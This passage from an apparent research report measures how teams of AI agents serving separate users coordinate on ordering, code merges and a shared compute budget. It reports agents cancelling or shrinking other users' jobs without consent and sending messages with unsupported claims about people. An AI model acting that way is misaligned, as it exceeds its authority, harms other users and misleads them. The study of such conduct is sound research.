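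The researchers then reran failed episodes with one change that blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams now honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when rerun without the change. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. The agents still served separate users, so much of the improvement probably came from knowing what someone else wanted. Even with the change, more than a quarter of the reruns failed.

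In both settings, someone had stated the need or request openly, so the agents did not have to infer a hidden payoff from behaviour. The difficulty was getting that information to the right agent and having that agent use it. The researchers recorded which facts reached an agent, which doesn't show what it concluded from them. The messages were also unreliable. A Claude model used as a judge found unsupported claims about a person in 58% of team episodes with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5, though nobody checked its judgments against human ones.

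Giving the programmers' agents a shared ranking also helped. On their own, teams merged the more valuable of two fixes first in 19% to 49% of cases, no better than a random order. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities achieved about 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator did. The agents learned from this ranking how much the other fixes mattered and also what someone in charge wanted, so it changed both their information and their goals.

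How agents treated each other depended on the model. On the research budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two episodes, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher overall. Each team consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent that never cancels other users' jobs shares a budget with one that often does.
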